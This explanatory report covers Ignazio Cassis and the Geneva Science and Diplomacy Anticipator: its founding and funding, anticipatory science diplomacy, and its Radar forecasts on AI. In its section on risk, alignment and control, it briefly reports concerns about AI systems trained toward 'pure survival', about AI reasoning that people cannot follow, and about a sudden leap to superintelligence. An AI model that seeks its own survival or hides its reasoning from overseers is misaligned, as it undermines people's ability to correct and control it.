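# Ignazio Cassis and the Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA)

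## What is GESDA, and how did the Swiss government create and fund it?

The Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA) is a Swiss foundation that tries to work out which scientific advances are likely over the next 5, 10 and 25 years, and to tell diplomats about them early enough to agree on rules and share the benefits. The Swiss Confederation and the Canton of Geneva created it in 2019, with the support of the City of Geneva. Its offices are at Campus Biotech, a life-sciences centre in the city, and it had a team of 25 at the end of 2024. It is legally an independent non-profit foundation, although its public founders still choose its president.

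Ignazio Cassis is the politician most closely associated with GESDA. He has headed the Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (FDFA), the Swiss foreign ministry, since late 2017. He is also one of the seven members of the Federal Council, the Swiss government, and held its rotating one-year presidency in 2022. The Federal Council decides as a body, and its president chairs the meetings but has no authority over the other six members. Its decisions about GESDA are therefore not Cassis's own, even those made during his presidency.

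### Why a host state would pay for forecasts

"International Geneva" is the usual name for the UN bodies, diplomatic missions, non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and research institutions based in the city. The Swiss Federal Council counted 37 international organisations there, missions from 177 UN member states, more than 380 NGOs and over 30,000 international civil servants in its 2019 funding request to Parliament, *Message concernant les mesures à mettre en œuvre pour renforcer le rôle*. Host-state policy is what Switzerland does and spends to keep them there. It covers legal privileges and immunities, interest-free building loans, rent subsidies, conference halls and security.

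In return, Switzerland gains influence and economic activity. Its officials have easy access to the people who run these organisations, and the Swiss Federal Council quoted the late UN secretary-general Kofi Annan as saying that hosting lets the country box in a higher weight class. According to figures from 2012, International Geneva accounted for 11.3% of the canton's output and about 1% of the country's. The Swiss Federal Council's later dispatch, *Message concernant les mesures à mettre en œuvre pour renforcer le rôle* (2025), cited a study that put direct federal tax receipts from the sector in 2019 at 124 million Swiss francs (CHF) and direct federal costs at CHF 152.7 million, a net cost of CHF 28.7 million a year. The case for paying therefore rests on influence and the regional economy.

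Geneva is also expensive, and other cities compete to host international organisations. According to the government in 2019, four bodies, including UNICEF, had considered leaving in the preceding years but decided to stay. Emerging topics, unlike established organisations, are not yet tied to any city. The Swiss Federal Council warned that if Geneva did not take them up quickly, rival cities would become the recognised centres for regulating whole new areas of society, and Geneva could be marginalised. On that reasoning, funding a body to identify new technologies early would help Geneva attract the negotiations that follow.

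GESDA is a bet that forecasting a subject will bring talks on it to Geneva. The government offered no evidence that it would, though the city that hosts the first serious talks on a subject could plausibly get the secretariat and the annual conference later. The initial funding was therefore small.

### From a working group to a foundation

The idea for GESDA predates Cassis's time in office. GESDA's *Our Story* traces the foundation's roots to Geneva+, a working group that the FDFA launched in 2015, when Didier Burkhalter was foreign minister, to look for ways of strengthening Geneva's role in global governance. The group concluded that Geneva needed an organisation that could assess the effects of new technology on world affairs and form partnerships between scientists, policymakers and companies, who were working separately. The policy around GESDA goes back further, to a joint strategy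 for International Geneva that the Confederation, the canton and the city agreed in 2013. In November 2014 the Federal Council sent Parliament its first dispatch on host-state policy, with a four-year spending ceiling.

On 20 February 2019, the Swiss government adopted the host-state dispatch for 2020–23 and approved the creation of the foundation, as it announced in the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council strengthens Switzerland's position as host state* (2019). The first official texts abbreviate the foundation's name to GSDA, but by December it was GESDA. The government wanted Geneva to be the best place to discuss the issues that would dominate the global agenda in the coming decades. It gave as examples advances in genetics, which were already changing health care and farming, and the impact of artificial intelligence on work.

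The Federal Council also named Peter Brabeck-Letmathe as the foundation's president and Patrick Aebischer as its vice-president. Brabeck-Letmathe had spent 50 years at the food company Nestlé, as chief executive and then as chairman. Aebischer is a neuroscientist who ran the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL) from 2000 to 2016. Neither was a diplomat, but Aebischer argued at the launch press conference that by combining their business and scientific networks they would be able to see what was coming and narrow the gap between technology and regulation. Brabeck-Letmathe said technology was moving so fast that "politics can't keep up". According to Swissinfo's *Switzerland moves to boost International Geneva*, Cassis told the same press conference that the foundation would concentrate less on Geneva's "classic" humanitarian concerns than on future problems, such as how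 to regulate fast-moving technologies like drones, automated cars and genetic engineering.

Work to set up GESDA continued through the rest of 2019. In May, Cassis appointed Matthias Egger, an epidemiologist who chaired the research council of the Swiss National Science Foundation, to the board as the Confederation's representative (FDFA, 2019). On 16 September, Cassis signed a general statement on International Geneva with the president of the cantonal government and a member of the city's executive (Swiss Confederation, Canton and City of Geneva, *Déclaration conjointe*, 2019). A day later, Parliament approved the host-state spending ceiling of CHF 103.8 million for 2020–23 (Swiss Federal Assembly, *Bundesbeschluss über die Massnahmen zur Stärkung der Rolle der Schweiz als Gaststaat*, 2019). The foundation was legally established that same month.

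GESDA's board met on 7 and 8 December to settle priorities, and GESDA (2019) announced that operations would start on 1 January 2020. The nine board members included Micheline Calmy-Rey, a former Swiss foreign minister; Fabiola Gianotti, head of the particle-physics laboratory CERN; and Jeremy Farrar, director of the Wellcome Trust, a large British medical charity. The board chose four initial fields: quantum technology and advanced AI; human augmentation; ecosystem regeneration and geoengineering; and the use of science in diplomacy.

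Official documents show that the Swiss government decided in February 2019 to create GESDA and that the foundation was established that September. Some accounts wrongly give 2013 or 2018 as the founding year. The 2013 date may come from the joint strategy for International Geneva or the founding of Campus Biotech, both of which date from that year.

The Confederation and the canton founded GESDA, although GESDA itself, in announcing a partnership, loosely called Cassis and Serge Dal Busco, then president of the cantonal government, its "founders". Geneva Solutions' *Ignazio Cassis*, an interview from 2020, introduces the minister as "one of the lead instigators". The documents show that Cassis inherited the host-state policy, its budget and the work of Geneva+. Within two years of his arrival at the ministry, the government had turned a working group's idea into a foundation, with start-up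 money from his department and a federal representative he had chosen on the board. Cassis seems to deserve credit for pursuing the idea, since a minister with other interests could have let it lapse.

### What the founders pay

For the pilot phase, from 2019 to 2022, the FDFA provided CHF 3 million over three years from the existing host-state budget. The canton and the city approved CHF 300,000 each for the same period, subject to votes in their own parliaments. Public funding totalled CHF 3.6 million, or CHF 1.2 million a year, with the Confederation paying five-sixths. The federal share, CHF 1 million a year, was about 4% of the average yearly host-state ceiling. The government's total host-state request for 2020–23 was CHF 111.8 million, slightly less than the CHF 117.2 million of the previous four years.

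Under GESDA's timetable, the board was to review progress at the start of 2022 and put a proposal to the founders. On 4 March 2022 the government responded in the Swiss Federal Council's *Science diplomacy* (2022), extending the foundation's mandate by ten years, to 2032, and promising CHF 3 million a year from 2023. The government called the pilot a success, citing the first edition of the Science Breakthrough Radar, GESDA's forecast of scientific advances, and a first summit with more than 900 participants. The board amended the statutes in April, and the federal authority that supervises foundations approved the changes in August.

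The yearly federal grant thus tripled, from CHF 1 million to CHF 3 million. Ten years at the new rate come to CHF 30 million, and the pilot money brings the total federal commitment to CHF 33 million. The government said its CHF 3 million would cover just under a third of the foundation's budgeted basic costs, which implies a basic budget of a little over CHF 9 million a year. Basic costs are staff, premises, communication, the Radar and the summit, but not GESDA's projects.

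Actual spending has been somewhat lower. The accounts in GESDA's *Rapport d'activités 2024* (2025) give these figures for the core budget:

| CHF million | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Confederation | 0 | 3.0 |
| Canton of Geneva | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| City of Geneva | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Private donors, for core activities | 3.2 | 7.3 |
| Core spending | 7.1 | 8.7 |
| Total spending, with projects | 7.6 | 13.4 |

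In 2024, then, the federal grant paid for about 34% of core spending and 22% of everything GESDA spent.

The zero for 2023 is odd because the new grant was to begin that year. GESDA may have booked the missing CHF 3 million in an earlier year. It spreads a grant over several years only if the contract sets yearly amounts, and otherwise books the whole sum in the year of signature or confirmation. In 2024, the year the federal money appears, GESDA also repaid a CHF 3 million loan it had taken out before 2023, but the matching amounts are not enough to show that the federal money paid off the loan. GESDA recorded a loss of almost CHF 2 million in 2023 and a surplus of CHF 0.9 million in 2024.

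When the Federal Council announced its extension in March 2022, the canton had not yet decided whether to extend its own funding. No text of the cantonal decision has been found, but the payments show that the canton did extend it. The canton now gives CHF 300,000 a year, a figure the Federal Council also reported in 2025. For the pilot phase, it had approved a total of CHF 300,000 over three years, so its annual support tripled, as the federal grant did. The city still gives CHF 100,000 a year.

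### Private money

Most of GESDA's income is private. Donations for all purposes came to CHF 11 million in 2024, about three-quarters of that year's revenue. The accounts list private funding for the core budget as a single line, so they don't show how much each donor gave, but several names are public. The Swiss bank UBS is the financial partner of the Open Quantum Institute, GESDA's largest project, which CERN hosts. Wellcome is a partner in a training programme for leaders, and its chief executive, John-Arne Røttingen, sat on GESDA's board at the end of 2024. Fondation Botnar, a Swiss philanthropic foundation, was the first partner of GESDA's impact fund, which was meant to finance projects, according to GESDA's *Rapport d'activités 2019-2020* (2025). The Fondation pour Genève, a private foundation that promotes the city's international role, signed its partnership in the presence of Cassis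 and Dal Busco. In 2024 GESDA also set up a President's Circle of large donors.

In 2024, donors funded GESDA itself and its quantum institute much more readily than its planned new projects. Private gifts to the core budget exceeded the plan by CHF 2.85 million, but project funding came to CHF 3.7 million against a budgeted CHF 13.9 million. Most of the shortfall came from projects that had not started, including "new solutions", for which GESDA had budgeted CHF 5 million and received nothing.

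### Federal savings and the review of 2027

In 2025 and 2026, donor governments cut their contributions to the UN, and organisations in International Geneva shed staff. Parliament had also ordered cuts to Switzerland's spending on international cooperation. No record of a cut to GESDA's grant in either year has been found, and the wider budget grew. The Swiss Federal Council asked for 5% more for the host-state credit than it had planned, which the FDFA would have to offset elsewhere in its budget. The Swiss Federal Finance Administration's *Budget 2026 avec PITF 2027–2029* includes an extra CHF 21.8 million for International Geneva, and the FDFA's *Federal measures for International Geneva* (2026) puts the whole rescue package at CHF 269 million. The emergency items in the 2025 dispatch are for rents, conferences, new diplomatic missions and cybersecurity, and do not include GESDA.

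In the same dispatch, the government requested CHF 3.38 million a year for 2026–29 for the governance of new technologies, the heading that covers GESDA. If the foundation's CHF 3 million all comes from this amount, only CHF 380,000 is left for everything else under the heading. The government also said that it wanted the bodies it supports there to finance more of their own work, and that it would reassess its share in 2027. The money for 2028 and 2029 still needed confirmation. The 2022 promise is therefore less firm than it looked. About CHF 18 million of the CHF 33 million covers the years up to the end of 2027, and the other CHF 15 million depends on decisions that the Federal Council and Parliament have yet to make.

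## What does Cassis mean by anticipatory science diplomacy?

Anticipatory science diplomacy means bringing scientists, diplomats, companies and citizens together to discuss the uses and rules of a technology before it becomes widespread. Cassis came closest to defining it in October 2022, while Swiss president. According to FDFA's *Switzerland's president touts value of anticipatory science diplomacy* (2022), he said the approach allows people to work on emerging issues "with as much common ground as possible" before handing them over to states. In his speeches, he mostly argues for the idea and leaves the method to GESDA, which published a full account of it in July 2025.

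### What anticipation adds to science diplomacy

In 2010 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) divided science diplomacy into three kinds. GESDA's framework paper, by Gual Soler (2025), in *Anticipatory Science Diplomacy*, builds on that division:

- **Science in diplomacy:** scientists give negotiators evidence. The reports of the UN's climate panel, for example, helped governments reach the Paris Agreement.
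- **Science for diplomacy:** scientific ties keep countries in contact when political relations are bad. American and Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit in 1975, during the Cold War.
- **Diplomacy for science:** governments join forces on work that no country could do alone. Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954 partly for this reason.

Critics later found the scheme too simple and objected, among other things, that "science for diplomacy" overstated the power of science to settle deep conflicts. In February 2025 the Royal Society and the AAAS reduced the three kinds of science diplomacy to two, the effect of science on diplomacy and the effect of diplomacy on science. The new scheme can include export controls and research-security rules, which restrict cooperation.

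Neither scheme deals with timing, and that is what anticipation adds. Gual Soler argues that diplomats have most influence during an "anticipatory window", which opens when an advance becomes conceivable and closes when people start using it in the real world. GESDA's framework for acting in that window has four pillars:

1. **Science anticipation.** Researchers identify the advances most likely to change people's lives, and GESDA publishes the results in the Radar.
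2. **Honest brokering.** GESDA brings the interested parties together without favouring any of them. In workshops that it calls "Anticipatory Situation Rooms", they learn about one another's motives, constraints and timescales, and design projects.
3. **Global action.** Some of the participants then build a small early version of an international programme or set of rules, which the UN system could later adopt.
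4. **Capacity building.** GESDA trains people in government, science and business to use forecasts in their decisions.

The training relies heavily on simulation. In GESDA's Quantum Diplomacy Game, players first explore a future in which quantum technology has matured without adequate governance. They then return to the present, play scientists, diplomats, companies, citizens or journalists, and negotiate measures that might have prevented the problems they saw. Finally, they discuss whether their choices would have improved the outcome.

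Other organisations also work on anticipation. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published a framework for the anticipatory governance of new technologies in 2024. Gual Soler considers GESDA's approach different because it also looks for benefits that countries might miss, while most others concentrate on risks. In the 2010 categories, the Radar is science in diplomacy, done earlier than usual, and the pilot projects are closer to diplomacy for science. Cassis often talks about science for diplomacy, whose power critics thought was overstated.

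### Cassis's case, from 2021 to 2026

Cassis addressed GESDA's first summit, in October 2021, by video. He said there was a growing feeling that "a new Cold War is about to be fought over ...". AP reported that he cited this concern as a major reason for creating GESDA, which he said would act as an "honest broker" and help spread the benefits of science to rich and poor countries. The pandemic made unequal access an obvious worry, since rich countries had plenty of vaccines and poor ones did not.

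In 2019 the government had given Parliament a more local reason, the need to keep Geneva ahead of competing cities. The two reasons are compatible, because rival powers may need a neutral place to talk and Switzerland gains by providing it. But states that think they are in a technological cold war also have strong reasons to keep their knowledge secret.

At the second summit, in October 2022, Cassis said that "GESDA is not a substitute to the legitimate actors of governance" but a tool for them to use, according to the FDFA. He had good reason to say so, because government ministers, including Singapore's foreign minister, were taking part in a GESDA summit for the first time, and the foundation has no mandate to make rules for their countries. Its president, the former Nestlé chairman Brabeck-Letmathe, likewise said that GESDA did not mean to replace the political process, according to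 GESDA's *The President of the Swiss Confederation takes part in the closing session*.

In 2022, Cassis also argued that diplomacy does not speed up when a problem is already doing harm: "Once the challenge is there, the opportunity is gone."

Cassis was most candid a year later, on 13 October 2023, at the launch of the Open Quantum Institute, which works to widen access to quantum computers. In his speech, *Open Quantum Institute*, Cassis (2023) said that AI was already shaping millions of lives and that experts expected quantum computing to be at least as disruptive. He cited the Radar's forecasts that quantum computers would have real-world uses within 10 years and that within 25 they would run simulations in chemistry and materials science that conventional machines cannot. But he admitted that nobody yet knew what the most important applications would be, or exactly how they would affect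 society. He also called GESDA's way of linking long-range forecasts to immediate action "new and untested".

Cassis also expected to be called naive. His answer, that people should not underestimate the human imagination, is weak. He added that he had yet to see a better proposal than science diplomacy. His example of CERN, where he was speaking, was stronger, because European governments had founded it at another time of great tension. But CERN's founders were sharing basic research, which is easier to share than a machine that could break the encryption protecting other countries' secrets.

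Three months later, at the World Economic Forum, Cassis spoke more openly about power. In *WEF 2024 Davos* (Cassis, 2024), he said that whoever controlled the most powerful quantum technologies would have an advantage that could radically change the balance between states, and that "we have to actively participate in shaping new rules for this new game". Switzerland, a small country with strong universities, has an obvious interest in preventing the largest powers from writing those rules alone.

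At the 2024 summit, Cassis launched a training programme, the Global Curriculum for Anticipatory Leadership, with Enrico Letta, a former Italian prime minister who chairs GESDA's Diplomacy Forum. GESDA's *Summit ends with new initiatives toward a global audience* lists host institutions in Istanbul, Madrid, Pretoria, San José and Singapore. The choice of cities fits Cassis's claim that the benefits should reach beyond a few rich countries. In his remarks, though, he put conflict first, saying that GESDA's aim, and the reason Switzerland had created it, was to prevent and manage conflicts over emerging technologies. That explanation leaves out the competition between host cities, which was prominent in 2019.

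By the next summit, on 15 October 2025, Cassis was defending science itself. Cassis (2025), in *Geopolitics of knowledge*, said that national interests trap scientific cooperation and that people question, manipulate and deny scientific findings. He used the phrase "geopolitics of knowledge" to mean that new technologies now affect the balance of power as well as ethics and law. He wanted governments to defend "evidence against ideology" and to make science a bridge between nations. He did not name Donald Trump, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss foreign minister warns against global tensions over science*.

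In the published text of that speech, Cassis named quantum computing, neurotechnology (devices that read or alter brain activity) and synthetic biology as the fields moving faster than politics. He did not mention AI, which is odd because the government's announcement the day before, FDFA's *The geopolitics of knowledge* (2025), had included AI among the summit's themes. The announcement had also given these three fields as Cassis's examples, so he probably did not drop AI at the last moment. Most likely, he chose fields close to GESDA's own projects, which included quantum computing and a new initiative on brain–computer interfaces. He had opened with AI in 2023, so the omission does not imply that he thought it unimportant.

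In January 2026, Cassis told an audience in Davos that closer links between science and diplomacy had become essential in fields "from global health to AI and digital governance" (Cassis, 2026, *Geneva Day*). Switzerland also chaired the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) that year, a security body whose members include Russia and the United States, and Cassis made anticipating technology one of its themes. At an OSCE conference at CERN on 7 May, he put AI first in a list of "strategic assets" that he said increasingly define sovereignty, and divided the world into those who design technologies, those who regulate them and those who depend on them (Cassis, 2026, *OSCE Conference ‘Anticipating technologies’*).

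Cassis also described the limits of forecasting most clearly in the May speech. Bodies like GESDA help governments anticipate, he said, but "anticipation without governance leads to instability". He proposed that states identify technologies early, assess them jointly, and cooperate where their interests still converge. This programme is more modest than the one he described in 2023, when he hoped quantum technology would unite nations.

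There is no record of a speech by Cassis at the GESDA summit of October 2026. The ministry's list, FDFA's *Speeches*, shows that his state secretary, Alexandre Fasel, gave the opening address on 14 October. Fasel chaired GESDA's Diplomacy Forum until September 2023. A news-agency report from the opening, La Télé's *L’IA et les records de vitesse de la science* (2026), describes AI as the centre of the summit and does not mention Cassis. He may have spoken or commented later.

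### The argument, step by step

Cassis has given several reasons for GESDA, but the case for starting early has changed little. It comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Technology develops faster than states can negotiate.
2. States agree more easily before their interests harden.
3. Forecasts are good enough to act on.
4. Therefore, states should start talking early.

The claim about speed is the least controversial. Gual Soler points to social media, big data and AI, which companies introduced before governments had given much thought to international rules. According to La Télé, Brabeck-Letmathe said at the 2026 summit that research that used to take years now took months, weeks or even days. But some technologies develop more slowly. In his 2023 speech, Cassis traced the idea of a quantum computer to the physicist Richard Feynman and others in the 1980s, and some four decades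 later its main uses were still uncertain. Diplomats have had plenty of time to discuss quantum computing, but no clear idea of what to agree on.

The second premise is sensible in theory. Before a technology exists, no government can be sure whether it will lead or lag, so a fair rule seems a reasonable safeguard to all of them. Later, the leaders have an advantage to protect and companies have money at stake. But governments often have a fair idea early on of who will lead. In quantum technologies, some of these interests were already entrenched before the talks began. Investment had reached $35 billion by 2022, according to a World Economic Forum figure that Cassis quoted when he launched the Open Quantum Institute.

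The historical evidence is mixed, and much of it is in GESDA's own framework paper. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 supports Cassis's view, since governments reserved the continent for peaceful research before anyone had found a way to exploit its minerals. Nuclear weapons are a counterexample, since the UN set up a commission to control them in 1946, when only the United States had any, and the effort failed as relations with the Soviet Union worsened. Some major successes came late. Industry had been making ozone-depleting chemicals for decades when governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out. States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993, more than 70 years after the gas attacks of the First World War, and it has led to the destruction of over 99% of declared stockpiles.

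In both of those late agreements, governments could see the harm they were trying to stop. Visible damage gives states a motive to act that a forecast rarely does. So the opportunity is not necessarily gone once the challenge arrives, although people can suffer the damage while governments wait.

How good the forecasts need to be depends on what states do with them. A government can hold a meeting about a technology that has only a reasonable chance of mattering, but to write a binding rule, it needs to know what the technology will do and who will use it. The title of Fasel's 2026 speech, "Anticipation is not prediction. It is preparation", suggests the less demanding standard. If the ministry means only that, GESDA's forecasts can be useful even if they are often wrong.

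The Radar covers around 40 fields, however, and diplomats who spend time discussing a technology that never arrives have less time for one that has. The argument therefore supports early talks on a few well-chosen subjects. It does not show that such talks will lead to rules. For that to happen, the common ground found by scientists, companies and a few diplomats must survive when they hand the issue over to states with money and security at stake. Cassis's speeches offer little evidence that it will, and this seems the most doubtful part of the case.

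### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the main difficulty with acting early. While a technology is new, society can still change its course cheaply, but nobody knows what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of Collingridge's examples was a British royal commission in the early days of motoring, which thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

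Cassis has stated both halves of the dilemma. In 2022 he said that the opportunity to act disappears once a problem arrives. In 2023, in a speech launching an institute meant partly to help shape rules for quantum computing, he said that nobody knew exactly what the technology would do to society. He did not connect the two points. In May 2026 he even complained that "we often decide before we fully understand", which is the usual objection to early regulation.

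Starting with small pilots and leaving the rules until later, as GESDA's framework allows, is a better reply than any in his speeches. Gual Soler proposes that "coalitions of the willing" of governments, companies, universities and charities try out a project without waiting for every country to agree. The UN system can then adopt and expand the project if it works, and the coalition can change or drop it without losing much if it fails. Both the Open Quantum Institute and the leadership curriculum began with three-year trial phases.

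This is close to Collingridge's advice. He recommended decisions that people could easily correct when they turned out to be wrong, and he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. A pilot fits that advice much better than a treaty, which may take years to negotiate and as long to amend. On this point the framework is stronger than the slogan about anticipation, because a pilot can be worth running even when the forecast behind it is poor.

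But a pilot provides information only about the uses its members choose to test. The quantum institute picked 18 problems from UN bodies and NGOs, such as finding new antibiotics and detecting water leaks. Work on these may show whether a quantum computer can help a charity, but it will reveal little about how an intelligence agency would use one. Many effects also appear only when millions of people use a technology, as traffic jams did with cars, so a small trial can't produce them.

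Pilots do even less about the problem of control. A coalition of the willing may leave out the governments and companies with the most powerful technology. They can keep building and selling while the coalition learns, and the later, binding agreement still needs their consent. If a rule has to bind everyone, a pilot only postpones the gridlock of consensus-based diplomacy that Gual Soler writes of "circumventing". A coalition can do much of the work of sharing computers or training officials without the holdouts, but it usually cannot stop a dangerous use without them.

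The reply therefore works best for spreading benefits, Cassis's main theme in 2021 and 2023, and less well for preventing conflict, which he has stressed since 2024. The reply also assumes that there is still time to act before a technology is widely used. Quantum computing was a convenient first case because few people depend on it yet. Hundreds of millions of people already use AI, so GESDA can anticipate only its next advances.

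## How has GESDA treated artificial intelligence?

GESDA has published forecasts of AI in its Science Breakthrough Radar since the first edition in October 2021, at first under the same heading as quantum computing. The early texts deal mostly with AI's potential uses and its shortcomings. The newest one often mentions safety but includes little about how people might lose control of AI systems. Recent AI progress in mathematics has been much faster than the Radar suggested.

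### How GESDA makes the Radar

GESDA draws its forecasts from online discussions it organises among leading researchers. An academic chairs the discussion of each topic, which lasts two to four hours. The participants consider which breakthroughs may lie ahead in each of four sub-fields, what stands in the way, and what might happen within 5, 10 and 25 years. GESDA's science writers turn the discussion into a brief, which the participants can edit and the chair approves. GESDA does not ask the participants to agree on the most likely future, and the AI briefs give no probabilities. GESDA names the participants but not who said what, so nobody can check later which of them was right.

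A small group chose the original topics. In 2020, GESDA drew up a long list by consulting 68 experts in workshops and interviews, and later added topics suggested by its board, its monthly reading digest and invited essays. GESDA (2022) admitted that the choice was "biased towards the research inclinations, worldviews and concerns" of the people involved. Most of the scientists who answered its survey were experienced researchers in Europe and North America. GESDA had selected them partly by h-index, a measure of how much a scientist has published and how often others cite it. That favours university professors, although companies do much of the leading work in AI. Patrick Aebischer, GESDA's vice-president, seems to have seen the problem. According to the proceedings of the 2021 launch (GESDA, 2022), he said there that big technology companies had hired some of the best AI researchers and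 that GESDA needed them in the discussion.

The survey produces a rating called "Anticipation Potential", which is meant to show where early action could matter most. In 2022, GESDA contacted 8,680 experts, and 743 replied. (It gave the response rate as 6.3%, but these numbers make it 8.6%.) It then calculated each topic's score as follows:

Score = 75% × average of (nearness in time, transformative effect, lack of public awareness) + 25% × existential impact

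"Existential impact" here meant any deep effect on human identity, society or the planet, not only a threat to survival. A topic scored higher if its breakthroughs were expected soon.

GESDA has since reversed that last rule, so a longer wait now raises the score. The current score is the plain average of ratings for the effect on research, the effect on people, societies and the planet, the openness of the field, and the time until major advances arrive. For example, a field rated 8 out of 10 for both kinds of effect and 5 for openness scores 5.5 if its advances are imminent (1 for time) and 7.75 if they are more than 25 years away (10 for time).

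GESDA says the rating measures how much room there is to shape a technology, not how urgent it is. That is reasonable, since a young field is easier to steer. But generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, therefore loses points for being mature. A diplomat who used the chart as a list of priorities would put off the technology that most needs attention now. The 2024 edition appears to have used yet another formula, so scores from different years are not comparable.

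### The growth of the Radar

More than 500 scientists contributed to the first edition. By the fourth, in 2024, GESDA had counted a cumulative total of 2,100 contributing scientists from 87 countries since 2021.

| Edition | Scientists since 2021 | Countries | Topics | "Breakthroughs" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 543 | 52 | 24 | 216 |
| 2022 | over 1,000 | – | 37 | – |
| 2023 | 1,542 | 73 | 42 | 324 |
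| 2024 | 2,100 | 87 | 40 | 348 |
| 2025 | over 2,400 | over 90 | 42 | – |

The figures for the first edition come from GESDA's UN briefing (2022), and those for 2023 and 2024 come from GESDA websites. GESDA launched the fifth edition at its October 2025 summit and labelled it "2026". The last row uses the numbers from GESDA's web page *The Anticipation Summit*, updated in September 2026. *About the Science Breakthrough Radar* (2026), another GESDA page, gives a total of 43 topics. There is no sign yet of a sixth edition, and GESDA now publishes briefs on a rolling basis.

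GESDA's count of breakthroughs rises whenever it adds a topic, regardless of scientific progress, so the number is less impressive than it sounds. When GESDA (2021) announced that it had identified 216 breakthroughs, it had fully assessed 18 topics, each with four sub-fields and three dates, and 18 × 4 × 3 is 216. The later totals are also multiples of 12.

### What the Radar forecasts for AI

In 2021, "advanced AI and quantum computing" was one of the Radar's four themes. By about 2023, the AI topic had four sub-fields: deeper machine learning; multimodal AI, which combines text, images and other kinds of data; intelligent devices, which run AI without a large data centre; and alternative AI, which covers approaches other than deep learning. Deep learning trains large neural networks on huge amounts of data and is the method behind today's chatbots.

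The newest brief, GESDA's *Artificial Intelligence*, has a different set of sub-fields. It is undated, but if it belongs to the fifth edition, its three horizons are about 2030, 2035 and 2050.

| Sub-field | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | Models learn from smaller, more varied datasets | Models combine more kinds of information; "ethical alignment mechanisms" come into practical use | Models show adaptive creativity |
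| World models and robots | Simple world models work in simulations | AI agents plan better in open-ended tasks; robots keep learning | Robots handle objects and explore as humans do |
| AI for science | Discovery speeds up in data-rich fields | Some fields use AI routinely for hypotheses and simulations | AI generates and tests theories on its own |
| AI foundations | AI becomes more robust and reasons about causes | New methods replace those based on correlation | Alignment with human values becomes standard |

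A world model is an AI system's internal picture of its surroundings, which it can use to predict the results of its actions. The brief treats the lack of good world models as a major weakness of language models. It also expresses doubt that larger models and more data alone will bring much more progress, and calls for new designs that learn more efficiently.

### Risk, alignment and control

The AI overview from about 2023 lists bias, invented answers, weak reasoning and heavy energy use as the main problems, and says that society should prepare for AI that outperforms people at many tasks. It does not mention alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what people want it to. The newest brief mentions alignment in three of its four sub-fields and calls safety "paramount".

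Most of this is general. GESDA says that developers should build in safety from the start, but not how to test whether they have succeeded. The brief is more specific in one passage, which advises against training AI systems in ways that reward "pure survival", so that they remain tools. The passage also reports a disagreement over whether an AI system's abstract reasoning must always be translatable into words or symbols so that people can follow it. Both points concern control, although the brief never uses the phrase "loss of control".

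The brief contains even less on governance. It identifies AI for science as the sub-field that most needs international cooperation, and the purpose of that cooperation is to speed up progress. It does not discuss what governments should do about a dangerous model or who should inspect one.

GESDA has published darker material on AI outside its dated forecasts. An essay for the 2024 Radar by Kingsley and Hall (2024), in *AI Futures*, dealt with AI in peace and war. *The Dawn of Exogenous Cognition and the Global Governance Imperative*, an article on GESDA's website, relayed a warning from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and colleagues that a sudden leap to superintelligence could catch humanity unprepared. GESDA describes its workshops as "opportunity-driven rather than narrowly risk-focused", and a panel that mostly discusses opportunities will probably produce a brief that is thin on risks.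 This gives some support to the charge of techno-optimism.

The order of the forecasts is also worrying. The brief says that early AI agents can already do useful work with little supervision, yet it expects practical alignment mechanisms only in about ten years and alignment as a standard feature in 25. Companies already train their models to follow human preferences, so GESDA's experts presumably had something more reliable in mind. If they are right, people will depend on AI agents for years before anyone can be confident what they will do. Since GESDA exists to give diplomats early warning, it might have made this the brief's main point.

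### How the forecasts look in late 2026

The five-year forecasts in the Radar's first edition fell due in October 2026. There is no record that GESDA has scored them, and its dated AI forecasts from that edition are hard to trace. The closest substitute from that period is one panellist's opinion rather than a Radar forecast. It came from Michael I. Jordan, a prominent machine-learning researcher, at a GESDA discussion, apparently in 2021. According to GESDA's *We, humans, have to be able to interpret what algorithms say*, he thought the great prize of the next ten years would be algorithms with common sense, and that "the formulating of new fundamental principles will need human scientists". Later editions provide better tests of GESDA's AI forecasts.

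GESDA's predictions were furthest off in mathematics. Its *2026 Executive Summary and Highlights* (2026) predicted only that tools such as AI would "assist mathematicians in their work". On AI for science, GESDA expects in its newest brief that discovery will speed up within five years in data-rich fields such as astronomy and genomics, but that AI will develop and test theories by itself only within 25 years.

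In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician, says that OpenAI used his method. The company denies this, so it is unclear how much the agents relied on human ideas. The AI's contribution is clearer in a second case. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. One of its models found the argument, and both its researchers and proof-checking software confirmed it, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), from the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

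AI was doing original mathematical research about a year after the fifth edition came out, so in this one subject, much of what the brief forecast for 25 years out came early. The five-year forecast was not wrong about astronomy or genomics, but it focused on the wrong kind of field. The experts seem to have assumed that data mattered most. Mathematics doesn't produce large volumes of measurements, but computers can check its proofs, which gives an AI system quick and reliable feedback.

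Jordan's remark has turned out to be more accurate. Most of the autumn's results proved or refuted old conjectures, which is different from formulating a new principle of nature.

The fifth edition's view of the overall pace of AI is harder to judge. GESDA wrote that progress was "unlikely to be a smooth continuation of current trajectories", and that experts increasingly agreed that new approaches were needed to improve performance significantly. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its mostly software-related tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours, compared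 with about one hour in March 2025, although the newer tasks are harder.

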